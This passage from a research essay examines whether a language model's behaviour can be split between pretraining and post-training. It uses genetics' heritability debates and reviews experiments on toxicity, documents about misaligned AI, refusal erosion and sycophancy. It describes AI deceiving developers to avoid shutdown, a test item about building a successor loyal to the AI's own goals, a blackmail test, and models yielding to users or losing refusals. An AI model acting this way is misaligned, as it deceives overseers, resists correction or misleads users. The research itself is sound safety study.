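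Lewontin noted that researchers can't test one human genotype in a range of environments. But a developer can copy a base model and post-train the copies in as many ways as the budget allows. The results form what geneticists call a norm of reaction, a record of how one genotype turns out in each environment. Lewontin wanted geneticists to study these records instead of variance shares. His example from real data was the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, where which of two genotypes survived better often depended on the temperature.

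Bourrat makes a different defense, arguing that a relationship can be causal even if it holds in few backgrounds, though one that holds in more gives a better explanation. Any causal relationship in a complex system may change when the background changes, and he suggests that this is one reason why psychologists have reproduced so few of their results, perhaps fewer than 40 percent. If dependence on the background disqualified a causal claim, most causal claims in psychology would have to be rejected too.

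This defense succeeds for the claim that pretraining text causes a behavior, but that claim was already compatible with Lewontin's argument. The defense supports percentage splits less well because, as Bourrat says, a positive heritability establishes a causal link without showing how large the link is or how easily it breaks down. A developer can follow his advice to report the background along with any effect, for example by naming the post-training recipe under which a corpus made a difference.

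The best evidence that interactions are often small comes from *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008). It found that additive effects typically account for over half of the genetic variance, and often close to 100 percent, across a range of traits and species. *Open problems in human trait genetics* cites a 2015 analysis of virtually all twin studies published between 1958 and 2012 as further support.

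These findings concern interactions among genes, so they are at most an analogy for interactions between training stages. They are also compatible with strong interactions in the underlying biology. Hill and colleagues explain the additive variance partly by how common the different gene variants are, and they say the explanation holds even when the genes' effects are not additive. Among the premortem models, for example, when nine in ten have each ingredient, 95.5 percent of the variance is additive, even though the interaction accounts for 77 of the 88 percentage points by which the two ingredients together raise the rate.

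Huang and Mackay (2016) answer such findings in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*. They show that models built on non-additive gene effects can also capture most of the genetic variance, so a large additive component doesn't reveal how the genes act. Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*, similarly argue that estimated additive variance is probably an artifact of gene interactions that persist under natural selection.

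The additive share can also vary widely between conditions. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (2026) reports on yeast grown in ten conditions. After 72 hours, genetic differences explained 95 to 99 percent of the variance in every condition, but the additive share ranged from 38 percent in a rich medium to 76 percent in cadmium chloride.

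Hill and colleagues' result is useful to a breeder, who selects from an existing population and wants to predict the next generation. A variance share could similarly help someone choosing among finished models guess which ones will show a behavior. It is much less useful to a developer who controls both stages and can build a combination that is rare or absent among existing models, because the developer needs to know how often that combination shows the behavior.

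Assuming additivity as a first approximation is like approximating a curve by a straight line, which Lewontin pointed out works well only near the point where the line touches the curve. The stage scores of Zhang and colleagues have this limitation.

### Gravity, electricity and corn

Physics has cases in which two causes act together and we can still say how much each contributed. The philosopher Elliott Sober begins *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988, reprinted in 1994) with a particle that both gravity and electricity accelerate. Newton's law of gravity gives one force from the masses and the distance between them, and Coulomb's law gives the other from the charges and the distance. Each law states the force its source produces alone, and the acceleration is the sum of the two parts:

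acceleration = gravitational force / mass + electrical force / mass

For this particle, what gravity contributed is the same as the difference it made. Without the electrical force, the particle's acceleration would be exactly the part due to gravity.

Even so, opposing parts give strange percentages, as the log-odds terms did. If gravity accelerates the particle downward by 10 meters per second squared and electricity accelerates it upward by 5, gravity's share of the net acceleration is 200 percent.

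A plant's height is different because no law gives the height that genes would produce without an environment, or an environment without genes. Sober distinguishes this problem from interaction by separating locality from additivity. Two causes are additive if each makes the same difference at every level of the other. A cause's contribution is local if its size depends only on facts about the case itself, not on comparisons with other cases. The particle meets both conditions.

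Suppose two bricklayers each lay 600 bricks a day alone but only 500 each when they work together, because they get in each other's way. Their effects aren't additive, since together they lay 1,000 bricks a day rather than 1,200. But we can still count how many bricks each of them laid in the wall.

A set of invented corn heights from Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, meets only the first condition:

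| Height in centimeters | SuperGro fertilizer | FastGro fertilizer | Green fertilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive strain | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| Normal strain | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| Cheap strain | 135 | 105 | 75 |

The effects are additive. Replacing the Cheap strain with the Expensive one adds 10 centimeters with any fertilizer, and replacing Green with SuperGro adds 60 with any strain. We can therefore divide the 70-centimeter difference between the shortest and tallest plants into 10 centimeters from strain and 60 from fertilizer. But we can't determine from the tallest plant alone how many of its 145 centimeters came from its genes. Dividing one plant's height would require locality as well as additivity.

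### Does post-training have an effect of its own?

If post-training resembled gravity, we could state its effect without naming a base model. The change it makes to the weights might be such an effect. The final weights are exactly the starting weights plus the changes from pretraining and the changes from post-training, and we can calculate each part from the record of a single run. This division is additive and local, like counting bricks.

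The changes to a model's weights can be divided between training stages, but its behavior doesn't change in proportion to its weights. The same post-training changes would have a different effect on another network, and adding them to the random weights that pretraining started from would not produce an assistant. The changes made in post-training also depend on the base model.

A reward comes closer to a force. A program that checks answers to mathematics problems gives the same score to the same answer, whichever model wrote it. At the optimum of penalized reinforcement learning, a given difference in reward adds the same amount to the log-odds of one response over another for every base model that can produce both. We can therefore state this effect of post-training without naming a base model, and we have a rule for combining it with the effect of pretraining.

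However, the law covers pairs of responses at an optimum that real training may not reach. The change in how often a behavior occurs also depends on the base model, because the same increase in log-odds changes different starting rates by different amounts. The helpfulness results of Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that actual fine-tuning doesn't add one fixed term.

Some training recipes might produce nearly the same behavior from any capable base model. For example, training a model to begin every answer with a particular greeting could bring the greeting's frequency close to 100 percent, whichever base model we started with. We could then state the final frequency without naming the base model, but we would have to name it to state the change. The recipe would add almost 100 percentage points for a model that never used the greeting and almost 40 for one that already used it 60 percent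 of the time.

### Northcott's choice of a baseline

Northcott thinks Sober and others gave up too early on dividing individual cases. He measures the strength of a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a specified alternative:

strength of a cause = effect with the cause − effect with the alternative

Each cause is replaced by an alternative while everything else stays the same, as in a controlled experiment. For the tallest corn plant, the alternative to its genes might be no genes, and the alternative to its environment might be interstellar space. The plant would not grow in either case, so genes and environment each have a strength of 145 centimeters. If the alternatives are instead the averages of the other two strains and the other two fertilizers, the strain has a strength of 7.5 centimeters and the fertilizer 45.

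On this account, the usual claim that genes and environment can't have unequal responsibility for an individual trait comes from choosing "no genes" and "no environment" as the alternatives without saying so. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, says that we can assign responsibility for an individual plant's height once we specify the contrast, though no single assignment is correct for every purpose. He answers the worry about locality by saying that other plants serve only as evidence of what this plant would have done, which is arguably a fact about this plant.

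His measure applies very well to a developer who controls both stages, because the developer knows which other corpus or recipe was available and can often train the alternative. The measure also suits decisions about how to spend money. In Northcott's example, a farmer whose field has equal parts of each strain and fertilizer can gain 5 centimeters in average plant height by planting only the best strain, or 3 centimeters by moving modestly toward the best fertilizer. If the budget instead pays for a smaller change of strain or a larger change of fertilizer, the gains are 2.5 and 7.5 centimeters. Whether genes or environment is the better investment therefore depends on which changes the farmer can afford.

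Still, the measure gives meaningful percentages only when the effects are additive. In the corn example, the plant is 52.5 centimeters taller than the average of the four plants that differ from it in both respects. The two effects, 45 and 7.5 centimeters, add up to that difference, so the fertilizer's share of it is 86 percent. In the original premortem example, the same procedure gives the two removal effects, 85 and 80 points, which add up to 165 and so are not portions of the 88-point rise.

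### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Someone who wants percentages could look for a scale on which the premortem effects add. Percentage points and log-odds don't work, but other scales do. On one such scale, a rate of 2 percent scores 0, 5 percent scores 1, 10 percent scores 2 and 90 percent scores 3. The text then adds 2 with or without the recipe, and the recipe adds 1 with or without the text, so the interaction is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0.

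For every four-cell table in which each ingredient raises the behavior both with and without the other, there is a scale on which the two effects add. The model with neither ingredient scores zero, and the model with both scores the sum of the other two models' scores. The interaction in such a table is called removable because it disappears on a scale that keeps the rates in the same order.

Removing the interaction doesn't settle the shares. The scores above attribute two thirds of the rise to the text. Scores of 0, 1, 9 and 10 also remove the interaction and keep the rates in order, but they attribute 90 percent to the text. The text's share could be anything between 50 and 100 percent, since the only requirement is that a rate of 10 percent scores higher than a rate of 5 percent. A developer would need an independent reason to prefer one scale. A theory of training could supply that reason,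 as it does for log-odds. A large table covering many corpora and recipes could also supply it, because a single scale would have to make all their effects additive while keeping every rate in order.

No such scale can remove a sign reversal. Northcott gives an example in which a farmer has an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant:

| Invented yield per plant | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
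|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 |

The new strain raises the yield from 4 to 8 in the old greenhouse and lowers it from 6 to 2 in the new one. On any scale that ranks higher yields above lower ones, the first change is positive and the second is negative. The effects are additive only if the two changes are equal, so they cannot be additive on any such scale. The same is true when an ingredient has an effect in one setting and exactly none in another.

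An analysis of variance here attributes none of the variance in yield to the strain, because both strains have an average yield of 5. It attributes 20 percent to the greenhouse and 80 percent to the interaction. Yet if the farmer can afford only one improvement, the new strain is the better choice, since it would add 4 to the yield while the new greenhouse would add only 2.

The effect of training on text about premortems could reverse if post-training punished premortems instead of rewarding them. Suppose the assistant uses a premortem in 5 percent of responses with neither the text nor the penalty, 20 percent with the text alone, 4 percent with the penalty alone, and 1 percent with both. A model that has read about premortems might produce enough of them for the penalty to take effect, and might then learn to avoid every version of the exercise. The text would raise the rate by 15 percentage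 points without the penalty and lower it by 3 with it. A developer could use both figures, but no single percentage could express both effects.

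## How strongly the stages interact in experiments

Invented tables can show that an interaction is possible, but measuring its size requires trained models. In each of four experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained several versions of a model on different text before post-training, then applied the same later step to all of them. The interaction is the gap between two versions after the later step minus the gap before it.

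In the premortem example, the model without the recipe still went through ordinary post-training. In most of these experiments, though, the model without the later step is a base model or only partly post-trained, so the second ingredient is a whole stage, or a large part of one, rather than a change of recipe.

### Toxic text and easier detoxification

Developers commonly filter abusive text out of pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps after post-training. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on some 20 billion tokens of filtered web pages and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. They varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent while keeping the amount of clean text constant, and trained each version twice with different random seeds.

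The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. Toxigen contains benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. An automated rater scored each continuation from 0 to 100. The results are average scores, and the interaction formula works the same way for them as for behavior rates.

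As the 4chan share of the training data rose to 20 percent, the base models wrote more toxic text. The researchers then tried steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes without changing its weights. They found directions in that activity that separate toxic from harmless text, then pushed it toward the harmless side in 30 of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. With steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10 percent. Above 10 percent, toxicity rose again but stayed lower than in the steered model trained without 4chan data.

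| Toxigen score | No steering | Weak steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.40 | 36.30 |
| 10% of text from 4chan | 49.50 | 16.25 |

interaction = 16.25 − 49.50 − 36.30 + 41.40 = −28.15

The 4chan text raises the score by 8.10 points without steering and lowers it by 20.05 with steering. Because the text's effect changes sign, no change of scale could make the effects of the text and steering additive. The sign also changes on Real Toxicity Prompts, where the text raises the score by 14.93 points without steering and lowers it by 4.74 with steering.

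Steering can also damage a model, which might have made the comparison unfair, so Li and colleagues measured prediction error on ordinary web text. Weak steering raised the error by 0.03 in both models, so the 4chan model's larger improvement did not come with more damage. Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's Toxigen score to 2.63 but raised that model's prediction error by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model.

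The proposed mechanism starts from the fact that a network represents more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions. Some concepts therefore have to share directions, and pushing the activity along one concept's direction disturbs the others. Li and colleagues measure this as

entanglement of a concept = largest absolute cosine between its direction and the direction of any other concept

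An entanglement of 0 means that a concept has a direction to itself, and an entanglement of 1 means that it shares one completely. The researchers suspected that concepts that are rare in the training text become more entangled. To test this, they trained very small networks to represent 12 sequences in 4 dimensions and varied how often some of them appeared. When the rare sequences became more common, their entanglement fell toward that of the others.

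Olmo-1B showed signs of the same effect. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each attention head to detect toxic text. On average, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the clean model. The two models differed more in how many heads had highly accurate classifiers, and steering acts on the heads with the most accurate ones.

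The mechanism is plausible but probably incomplete. The models' ability to recognize toxic text kept improving as the 4chan share grew, but the benefit under steering peaked at a share of about 10 percent. If a clearer representation were all that mattered, the benefit should have kept growing too. It may have peaked because the models' tendency to write toxic text was also growing, which left more for steering to remove.

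The results for fine-tuning and preference optimization are better evidence about whether stages interact than the steering results, because steering is not a training stage. This table compares the model trained on data with 10 percent 4chan text to the clean model after each kind of later step.

| Later step | Effect of 4chan text, Toxigen | Interaction | Effect of 4chan text, Real Toxicity Prompts | Interaction |
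|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.10 | | +14.93 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.65 | −9.75 | −2.22 | −17.15 |
| Preference optimization | −11.41 | −19.51 | −16.65 | −31.58 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | −3.05 | −11.15 | −6.16 | −21.09 |
| Weak steering | −20.05 | −28.15 | −4.74 | −19.67 |

The effect of the 4chan text has the opposite sign in every row after the first. The reversal after supervised fine-tuning is small, and Li and colleagues give no margin of error for it, so the safer conclusion is that fine-tuning erased the difference between the two models. That is still a large interaction, because if the effects were additive, the 4chan model would have remained 8 points more toxic on Toxigen and 15 points more on the other test.

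The result is much clearer for preference optimization, which lowered the clean model's Toxigen score by only 2.54 points (from 41.40 to 38.86) but lowered the 4chan model's by 22.05 (from 49.50 to 27.45). A developer who tried the method only on a model trained on clean text would have concluded that it does little to reduce toxicity.

### Documents about aligned and misaligned AI

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues ends that its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them to avoid being shut down. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about such systems makes it behave like them. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model received ordinary text, and another received text filtered to remove most discussion of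 AI. For other models, the researchers added millions of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a tempting choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned option. These documents made up about 1 percent of the text when the researchers spread them throughout training.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations for supervised fine-tuning and 270,000 pairs of responses for preference optimization. Each test question had two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The test had 2,671 questions about situations that the synthetic documents also covered, and 1,503 from a textbook for which the researchers wrote no documents.

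The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer to the first set of questions. "At the end" means that the documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining and made up half of that text.

| Text before post-training | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
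| Aligned-AI documents at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned-AI documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned-AI documents at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Any two rows form a four-cell table. In the rows for ordinary text and for aligned-AI documents throughout, the documents lower the rate by 35.5 points before post-training and by 21.7 points after it, so 61 percent of the gap persisted and the interaction is 13.8 points. The size of the interaction depends on the wording of the test. The base models were told in the question that they were an AI, but the post-trained models in the table were not. When the researchers began the conversation by telling the post-trained models that they were AI assistants, the gap was 28.6 points, or 81 percent of the gap before post-training.

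The order of two models changed in the case of misaligned-AI documents throughout training. These documents raised the rate by 6.1 points in the base model and lowered it by 8.0 points after post-training:

interaction = 26.9 − 50.8 − 34.9 + 44.7 = −14.1 points

Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect that Li and colleagues found, in which early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier for post-training to target. The change of order appears with all four of the introductory instructions that Tice and colleagues tried, and also on the textbook questions. On those questions, the two base models chose the misaligned answer at almost the same rate, 40.1 and 39.6 percent. After post-training, the rate was 19.0 percent for the model trained on text about misaligned AI and 29.2 percent for the ordinary model.

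There are reasons to be cautious about the reversal. Tice and colleagues took the ordinary model's pretraining from an earlier project, and the models with documents throughout saw their training text in a different order. The models that received documents only at the end make a cleaner comparison because they are continuations of the ordinary model, and post-training did not reverse their results. Misaligned-AI documents at the end raised the rate of misaligned answers by 28.8 points before post-training and by 10.8 points afterward. Documents confined to midtraining gave similar gaps of 22.5 and 9.7 points. In the model that did reverse, the rate had already dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, although the proportion of documents about misaligned AI stayed the same, and Tice and colleagues have no explanation for the drop. They had the resources for only one pretraining run per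 model, so the reversal could be specific to that run.

Another reversal in the same data is easier to trust. Post-training lowered the ordinary model's rate from 44.7 to 34.9 percent but raised the rate of the model with aligned-AI documents at the end from 0.9 to 15.2 percent, an interaction of 24.1 points. Models that read the aligned-AI documents throughout training or only in midtraining also got worse in post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their post-training data, which taught models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests from users, and the documents and test, which concerned deception and the pursuit of power.

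Post-training seems to have pulled all the models toward the middle. The base models in the table range from 0.9 to 73.5 percent, while the post-trained models range from 13.2 to 45.7 percent. The invented training recipe that makes nearly every base model use the same greeting has a similar effect.

### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tried to repeat the experiment under more realistic conditions. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned-AI documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned-AI documents. A third copy received neither. All three then went through the same reasoning post-training, with supervised fine-tuning and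 reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

As expected, the model trained on documents about aligned AI did best on the two-answer questions, and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less related to the documents.

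The order mostly disappeared in conversations. OpenAI ran seven conversational tests, and the models trained on aligned-AI and misaligned-AI documents scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on aligned-AI documents did better on a version of the blackmail test from Anthropic's study. The model trained on misaligned-AI documents did better on the Alignment Generalization Benchmark, which poses difficult tradeoffs in fields such as health and law and grades responses for qualities like concern for long-term consequences.

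Confirming that the benchmark result is a sign reversal, as it appears to be, requires a measurement from before the later stage. OpenAI describes testing the models after training and tracking their scores during reinforcement learning. Neither shows how the models compared immediately after training on the documents. The misaligned-AI documents might have lowered the score at first, in which case reasoning training reversed their effect, or they might have raised it from the start. Without those earlier scores, the first column of the four-cell table is empty, and the interaction could be large, small or zero.

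Some evidence suggests that the documents helped from the start. Both models trained on documents did at least as well on every conversation test as the model trained on none, and they did substantially better on this benchmark. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may have made the subject more salient to the models. It also hypothesizes that documents about failures help a model learn good behavior faster during reinforcement learning, which would be an interaction between the stages. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

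After reasoning training, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where they acted as agents, for example by writing code or working through long documents. The model trained on aligned-AI documents scored best on two of these tests and worst on another, so the documents made no consistent difference to how it acted as an agent.

### Differences that appear only in the next stage

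In the experiments so far, the base models usually differed visibly before post-training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for differences that stay hidden until a later stage. They made six copies of an early version of OLMo-2-1B that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, then put all six through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

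The most important comparison is between models trained on general web text and on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models scored within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general knowledge, so a developer would have treated them as interchangeable.

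The researchers then applied preference optimization with general data about which responses people or AI raters would prefer. This data was meant to make the models more helpful, and as a side effect it eroded their refusals. The version with web text lost 32.2 points and the version with safety text lost 24.0, which gives these averages over three sets of harmful requests:

| Refusal of harmful requests | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization |
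|---|---|---|
| Web text last | 89.5% | 57.3% |
| Safety text last | 88.2% | 64.2% |

interaction = 64.2 − 88.2 − 57.3 + 89.5 = 8.2 points

The safety text lowers refusal by 1.3 points before preference optimization and raises it by 6.9 points afterward. The 1.3-point drop is small enough to be chance variation across the three seeds, so the effect may not have changed sign. The safety text may have had no effect until the last stage.

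Part of the interaction could come from the percentage-point scale. When a model already refuses about 90 percent of harmful requests, there is little room for an advantage to show. We can estimate how much this matters with log-odds. The safety text's final advantage is 0.29 in log-odds. If it had been the same after supervised fine-tuning, the safety-text version would have refused 91.9 percent of requests, 2.4 points more than the web version. The scale would then explain 4.5 of the 8.2 points. The other 3.7 points are the gap between 91.9 percent and the observed 88.2 percent, so a hidden difference probably remains even after allowing for the ceiling.

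The result also held when Lu and colleagues changed the later stage. They used reinforcement learning to teach both versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4 and 58.7 percent accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the version with web text and by 6.1 points in the version with safety text, an interaction of 10.8 points. On a second arithmetic task, the interaction was 7.7 points.

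The reversal was clearer in Pythia-1B, a model from a different family. The version with safety text refused less often than the version with web text after supervised fine-tuning (79.6 versus 84.3 percent) but more often after preference optimization (69.1 versus 59.0 percent), an interaction of 14.8 points. However, the two versions were not well matched at the start, so this result is better evidence for an interaction than for a hidden difference.

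The order of the pretraining data also mattered. In another test, two models were pretrained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. The model trained on the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points of refusal during preference optimization, while the model trained on it first lost 35.9. Even a complete list of a model's pretraining data would therefore not be enough to predict how much of its refusal will survive.

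Lu and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for how the safety text protected refusal. Preference optimization changed the weights of both versions by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety text did not work by making the model harder to train. The model also had not just memorized phrases for refusing. Another version was trained on prose about how AI models should behave, which contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, and it gained no consistent protection. The researchers found nothing in the models' internal activity that explains the difference.

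The safety text preserved a habit of refusing, which is not the same as safety. The version of OLMo-2 with the safety text also refused more harmless requests, and the two versions' responses differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as rated by a classifier. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of ten phrases near the beginning. When they checked this measure with a trained classifier, the interaction was nearly as large.

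*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found the same pattern with documents about a desired persona, where the interaction was 8.7 points. Developers can therefore miss most of what pretraining text does if they judge it by testing the base model, or even the model after its first round of fine-tuning.

### How far the results carry over to commercial models

The experiments with the clearest interactions used the smallest models. Li and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters, trained on 20 to 50 billion tokens before post-training, far less than a commercial model. Tice and colleagues used 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on ten times as much text, but tested them only by having them choose between two written answers. OpenAI used the most realistic model and tests, and found the least interaction.

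The studies also differ in how many times they repeated training. Lu and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization with three seeds, and the interaction was several times larger than the variation between seeds. They did not repeat the last part of pretraining with three seeds, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the result depends on a single run of that part. However, their results from a second model family and from a new run with less repetition of the safety text make an accident unlikely. Li and colleagues pretrained each model twice. Tice and colleagues and OpenAI had one run for each condition, which is enough to establish a gap of 30 points but is weak evidence for a gap of 5.

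The hidden difference in refusal is therefore the best established of these interactions, though also one of the smallest. The reversal in toxicity after preference optimization is larger and appears at several levels of 4chan text, but it needs to be replicated in a model with a normal amount of pretraining. The change of order with misaligned-AI documents is the least well established.

Lu and colleagues also tested how the interaction changes as a model gets more pretraining. They added the same 500 million tokens at later points in the training of OLMo-2-1B:

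| Pretraining before the final text | Final text as a share of earlier training | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The first figure is 9.1 rather than 8.2 because this comparison includes test requests that overlap with the safety text. The middle figure is uncertain because it varied by 4.5 points between seeds. The interaction had almost disappeared by 4 trillion tokens.

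The effect may still matter for commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens, because the final text made up a smaller share of training in the later version. When the researchers gave the early version only 5 million tokens of final text, the interaction nearly vanished there too, and with 50 million it was clearly present. To reach a 1 percent share after 4 trillion tokens, a developer would need 40 billion tokens of final text, which is less than the 100 billion tokens of midtraining that Olmo 3 received. None of these experiments tested a share that large in a model that had trained for so long.

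The quantity of documents may also help explain why OpenAI found so little effect. If its model was pretrained on at least a trillion tokens, the 340 million tokens of documents were at most 0.034 percent of that, and OpenAI mentions that this may have been too small. But the documents did change the model's answers to the two-answer questions, so quantity can't be the whole explanation for why they didn't affect its conduct as an agent.

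These experiments show that large interactions between stages occur in trained models, but they can't show how common interactions are. Researchers chose the behaviors and the training text partly because they expected the stages to affect each other, and a surprising reversal is more likely to attract attention than a gap that stays the same.

### Where an additive account would have been accurate

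Some of the tables are close to additive. The simplest gives the prediction error of the models that Li and colleagues trained. The clean model had an error of 2.60. The 4chan text alone raised it to 2.62, weak steering alone raised it to 2.63, and the two together raised it to 2.65. The interaction in prediction error is therefore zero, though the same four models had an interaction of 28 points in toxicity.

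After preference optimization, the OLMo-2 version trained with safety text scored about 0.9 points lower on four standard tests of general ability than the version trained with web text. The gap was already there after supervised fine-tuning. Training both versions to find greatest common divisors raised their accuracy from near zero by almost the same amount.

The aligned-AI documents come fairly close to additivity on the textbook questions, if we use the results for post-trained models that had been told they were AI assistants:

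| Misaligned answers, textbook questions | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 5.9% | 9.6% |

If the effects were additive, the last cell would be 5.1 percent. That prediction is off by 4.5 points, which is small compared with the documents' effect of about 30 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from the documents.

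The refusal results after 4 trillion tokens are also nearly additive, so a developer could have predicted the effect of preference optimization on refusals without knowing whether the model was last trained on safety text or web text.

In each of these cases, at least one of the two ingredients barely changed what was measured. The 4chan text and weak steering both barely changed prediction error, the choice of final text barely changed arithmetic, and post-training barely changed the ordinary model's answers to the textbook questions. Two effects add up when one of them is close to zero with or without the other ingredient. A percentage split is then accurate, but it attributes nearly all of the change to one ingredient. None of the four experiments produced a clear case in which both ingredients changed a behavior a lot and their effects still added up.

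## How the answer changes with what is measured

The experiments on interaction mostly described each model by an average, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. An average can stay the same even when the individual cases change. Suppose a base model gives way to the user on questions 1 to 50 of a 100-question test, and the finished assistant gives way on questions 51 to 100. Both give way half the time, so the rate would look inherited from the base model, but which questions they give way on would look like a result of post-training. Huang and Cai found something close to this when they studied sycophancy.

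### A planted verdict and a user who pushes back

The study tested 741 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. The checkpoints came from 30 lineages, each a training path that ends in a released model, and 504 of them were from pretraining.

Each test begins with a short first-person account, such as that of someone who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether the action was morally wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves and run every account with each of the two verdicts, so every checkpoint starts from the same verdicts. The user then states an opinion, questions the answer ("Are you sure?") or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The researchers use 240 moral accounts and, at some checkpoints, also 240 factual claims.

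The amount of yielding to a stated opinion is

amount = flip rate after an opposing opinion − flip rate after a neutral remark

where the flip rate is the average probability that the second verdict differs from the planted one. The neutral remark matters because some models abandon a planted verdict without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so 46 percent of the time.

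### How much the models yield

In most lineages, the models already yielded before post-training. Across 29 lineages, the amount of yielding changed by a median of 11 percentage points between the base model and the released one, increasing in some lineages and decreasing in others.

Yielding emerged at different times in different lineages. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first available checkpoint. In Olmo 3 7B, yielding rose from 24 to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers introduced text that included instructions. Apertus v1 8B yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, which raised the amount from 10 to 27 points, although its pretraining text had also included instruction-style material.

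The Olmo 3 result shows that the answer can depend heavily on where we draw the line between stages. The yielding appeared before post-training, so a two-stage account would assign it to pretraining. But it appeared together with the kind of text that developers mainly use in post-training. The timing makes that text a plausible cause, though nobody repeated the run without it to check.

Even the direction of the later change depends on the questions. The post-training that produced Olmo 3 7B Instruct lowered yielding on the moral accounts but raised it from 39 to 50 points on the factual claims.

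A different definition of sycophancy can also reverse the conclusion about timing. Huang and Cai cite an anonymous 2026 paper, *Locating sycophancy across training stages in open language models*, which looked at whether models give up their own correct answers when a user challenges them without offering an opinion. The paper found that this behavior was largely absent from the base models it could measure but appeared after post-training. Giving up one's own correct answer is a narrower behavior than giving up a planted verdict that may be right or wrong, so both findings can be true.

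### Which questions they yield on

To compare patterns, Huang and Cai recorded how much the user's opinion changed the log-odds of a flip on each account. They call the resulting list of 240 numbers an item map. They tested how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts the released model's map.

Two maps could agree just because both models are unsure about the same accounts. The researchers therefore first predicted the released model's map from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added that checkpoint's map and measured the improvement:

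score = 1 − (error using unpressured answers and map) / (error using unpressured answers alone)

Each prediction was fitted on four fifths of the accounts and tested on the rest. A score of 0 means the earlier map adds nothing, and a score of 1 means it removes all the remaining error.

The table gives the scores for six released models that share their base models with other released models, called siblings. The last column uses whichever sibling predicted the map best.

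| Released model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

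The base models predict at most 0.15 of the maps, while the checkpoints after preference optimization predict between 0.85 and 0.98. These models had only reinforcement learning left after preference optimization, so the high scores mainly show that this last step changed the maps very little.

The low scores of the base models and the siblings are better evidence that the maps formed in post-training. If the base model determined the map, two models built on it would yield on much the same accounts. Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training even starts from a fine-tuned checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, yet each released model's map predicts little of the other's.

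In the peanut account, for example, the probability of a flip rose from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3 when the user disagreed, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own Instruct model. Both models come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base.

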